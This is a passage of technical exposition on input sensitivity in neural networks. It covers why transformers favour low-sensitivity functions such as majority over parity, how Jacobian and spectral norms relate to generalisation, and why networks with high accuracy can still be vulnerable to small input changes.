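Several groups have used sensitivity to study what transformers learn most easily. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. They measured average sensitivity divided by n, the number of input bits. This is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output, and it is about ½ for a function chosen at random from all functions of n bits. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had values close to zero, while LSTMs had much higher ones. With the usual starting weights, both had low values, and the transformers' were lower.

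Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Almost certainly, no two of these strings differ in only one bit, so the data do not directly determine the function's sensitivity. Both kinds of network became more sensitive during training, but once they fitted every label, the transformers were far less sensitive than the LSTMs.

Hahn and Rofin explain this by how attention works. Attention averages over all n positions, so without normalisation, flipping one bit changes the output at other positions by an amount of order 1/n. A highly sensitive transformer must amplify these small changes, which it can do in its normalisation layers, because they divide by the spread of a token's coordinates. This amplification depends on precisely tuned weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that for long inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights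 causes a mean squared change in a ±1 output of at least the average sensitivity divided by n, up to a term that shrinks with width. This lower bound is 1 for parity and approaches zero for majority.

Parity solutions therefore lie in very sharp minima of the training loss, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity and stayed orders of magnitude lower for majority and for the first bit. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, labelled by random functions. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and fitting them led to flatter minima.

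In 2026, Kövér and colleagues showed that average sensitivity does not fully explain which functions are hard. They studied transformers with random weights and normalisation layers that can amplify without limit. When inputs are long enough, a transformer of this kind that is wide enough for its depth almost surely has many inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. A function chosen at random from all functions of n bits has at least one such input only about 63% of the time. The transformer result rules out parity for long inputs, but also the function that returns the first bit, whose average sensitivity is only 1. It doesn't rule out majority, whose average sensitivity is higher, because majority has exponentially many inputs where no flip matters. The result concerns very long inputs, and transformers easily learn the first-bit function at moderate lengths.

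Vasudeva and colleagues extended the idea to images by adding noise to one patch at a time and recording how often the prediction changed. On CIFAR-10 training images, the rate was 0.5% for a small vision transformer and 8.3% for ResNet-18, a convolutional network with similar training accuracy. The gap was smaller between large pretrained models on ImageNet (1.9% and 3.4%) and when the noise covered the whole image. The less sensitive transformers were more robust to corruptions such as blur and bad weather, and training one to be even less sensitive made it more robust still. These are all average-case tests, so they don't show that transformers are more robust to attacks.

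A preference for low sensitivity can also be a disadvantage. Peters, Zambianco and colleagues (*Trapped by simplicity*, 2026) trained transformers on noisy inputs labeled with the true function's values on the clean inputs. The best predictor for noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true function, because noise weakens products of many input bits the most. The transformers recovered some parities and majorities of a few bits, but they typically failed on randomly chosen functions.

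Transformers can still learn functions with a high *maximum* sensitivity, and majority is the clearest example. Kövér and colleagues recorded how often each level of sensitivity occurred in transformers trained on majority, and found clusters at zero and at half the string length, as the true function requires. Hahn and Rofin give majority's sensitivity at balanced inputs as n, the string length, which is about twice the correct value. Sampling can easily miss the inputs where sensitivity is highest. If a network computed AND on 20 bits, the only such input would be all ones, and a sample of 10,000 random strings would include it only about 1% of the time.

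*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports further evidence from small transformers that learned AND on strings of up to 256 bits. Half of the strings were all ones, so that "yes" and "no" would be equally common, and about 35% had exactly one zero. A network succeeded if it labeled at least 95% of the strings correctly, which required it to be right about the all-ones string and at least 85% of the strings with one zero. At 256 bits, its sensitivity at the all-ones input must therefore have been above 200. The sensitivity of AND at that length, averaged over the training strings instead of all possible strings, is about 128, so a high average over the data does not prevent learning either.

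Altabaa and colleagues also found that their transformers could not fit parity even on the training strings. With eight-bit strings, training accuracy was between 50% and 59%. Hahn and Rofin got some transformers to learn parity on 25 bits, so the difficulty depends on the design and the training. Average sensitivity correctly predicted whether the transformers would learn six of nine kinds of task. The other three had low average sensitivity, but the transformers failed to learn them.

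Kövér and colleagues prove a limit on the maximum for transformers whose normalisation layers add a small constant ε to the variance, as is done in practice to avoid dividing by zero. If the input is long enough, no single flip can change a given transformer's output by a fixed margin. But with four layers and a typical ε of 10⁻⁵, the input must be longer than about 10²⁰ bits for the bound to apply, even ignoring its other constants.

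### Sensitivity and test performance

A simpler function should generalise better, meaning that its performance on training data carries over to new data. Novak and colleagues found that the mean Jacobian norm correlates with the gap between training and test performance, which supports this. All 2,160 networks in their CIFAR-10 comparison labelled every training image correctly, so differences in the gap reflect only performance on new images. The number of parameters was a poor guide to complexity, since the best network had about 10,000 times as many as the smallest one that could fit the data.

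"Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks" compared pairs of networks that differed in only one training choice. Correct labels, augmented data, ReLU units and small training batches each improved generalisation and lowered the mean Jacobian norm. The norm was much lower near the training data than along random paths through the input space.

The link was weaker for individual test images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than correctly classified ones. This is because the network is confident in some of its errors, and saturation makes the norm small when the network is confident. Saturation may also explain part of the overall correlation, because a network that is unsure about more images tends to have a higher mean norm and make more errors. The weaker correlation for the logits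 is consistent with this.

The spectral norm can also track test error when averaged over the data. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) trained image classifiers of increasing width, with up to 20% of the training labels randomised. As width grew, test error rose to a peak around the point where the network could just fit every label, then fell. The root mean square of the spectral norm over the training images rose and fell with it. This is consistent with the law of robustness, under which fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many parameters. With ten classes, the Frobenius norm is so closely tied to the spectral norm that it would have to show much the same pattern.

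Gamba and colleagues also relate these slopes to the sharp minima that Hahn and Rofin studied. Let W be the first layer's weight matrix, and let g be the gradient of an output with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to W has length ‖g‖ · ‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to the input x has length at most ‖W‖ · ‖g‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. An output that is steep in the input must therefore also be steep in the weights, unless ‖W‖ is large or ‖x‖ is small.

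Theorists have tried to turn these correlations into guarantees. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that with high probability

test error ≤ share of training examples with a margin below γ + a term of order B · P · T / (γ√N),

up to logarithmic factors and a small additional term. Here N is the number of training examples, B is the typical length of an input, P is the product of the layers' spectral norms, and T depends on how far the weights are from fixed reference values. The proof counts how many essentially different functions the network can represent. If P is small, a small change to any layer's weights changes the output only slightly, so a limited set of networks approximates all the others. Dividing by γ makes the bound insensitive to rescaling the logits. But layer-norm products are usually so large that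 the guaranteed error rate exceeds 100%.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, used average-case sensitivity instead. They added Gaussian noise to the output of one layer and found that later layers shrank it relative to the signal. A layer with a low stable rank does this when the signal lies along its sensitive directions. Small random errors in the weights should then do little harm too, so a compressed network with far fewer parameters can replace the original. Fewer parameters mean fewer possible functions and so a tighter bound. The bound was orders of magnitude better than earlier ones, but it was still too loose to guarantee a useful error rate, and it applies to the compressed network, not the original.

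Large comparisons of such measures were discouraging for products of norms. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared about 40 measures. Many of the measures based on norms predicted generalisation poorly, and some tended to be larger for networks that generalised better. Measures of how flat the loss is around the learned weights did better. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, found that every measure they tested failed in some settings. Gamba and colleagues found that the product of layer norms followed test error, but they varied only the width of each kind of network, whereas Jiang and colleagues varied many training choices at once.

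### Why accurate networks can be vulnerable

Test accuracy depends only on a network's labels at the test images. If every test image had a tiny pocket of errors nearby and no real images fell inside the pockets, test accuracy could be 100% while robust accuracy was zero. Random noise would almost never land in a pocket, because in 3,072 dimensions a ball of radius 0.01 has only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the volume of a ball of radius 0.1. The errors can also lie across a flat boundary, as in the two-ball model of Sutton and colleagues.

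A network that is very steep in some directions can still generalise well. This is consistent with bounds based on the Lipschitz constant, which guarantee a small gap between training and test error only when the constant is low relative to the margin, and don't imply a large gap when it is high.

The correlation found by Novak and colleagues is also compatible with vulnerability to small input changes, because it only compares networks with one another, and even the least sensitive of them can misclassify points close to its inputs. It does not imply that lowering a network's sensitivity will make it more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the Frobenius penalty of Hoffman and colleagues greatly reduced the norm but slightly lowered test accuracy.
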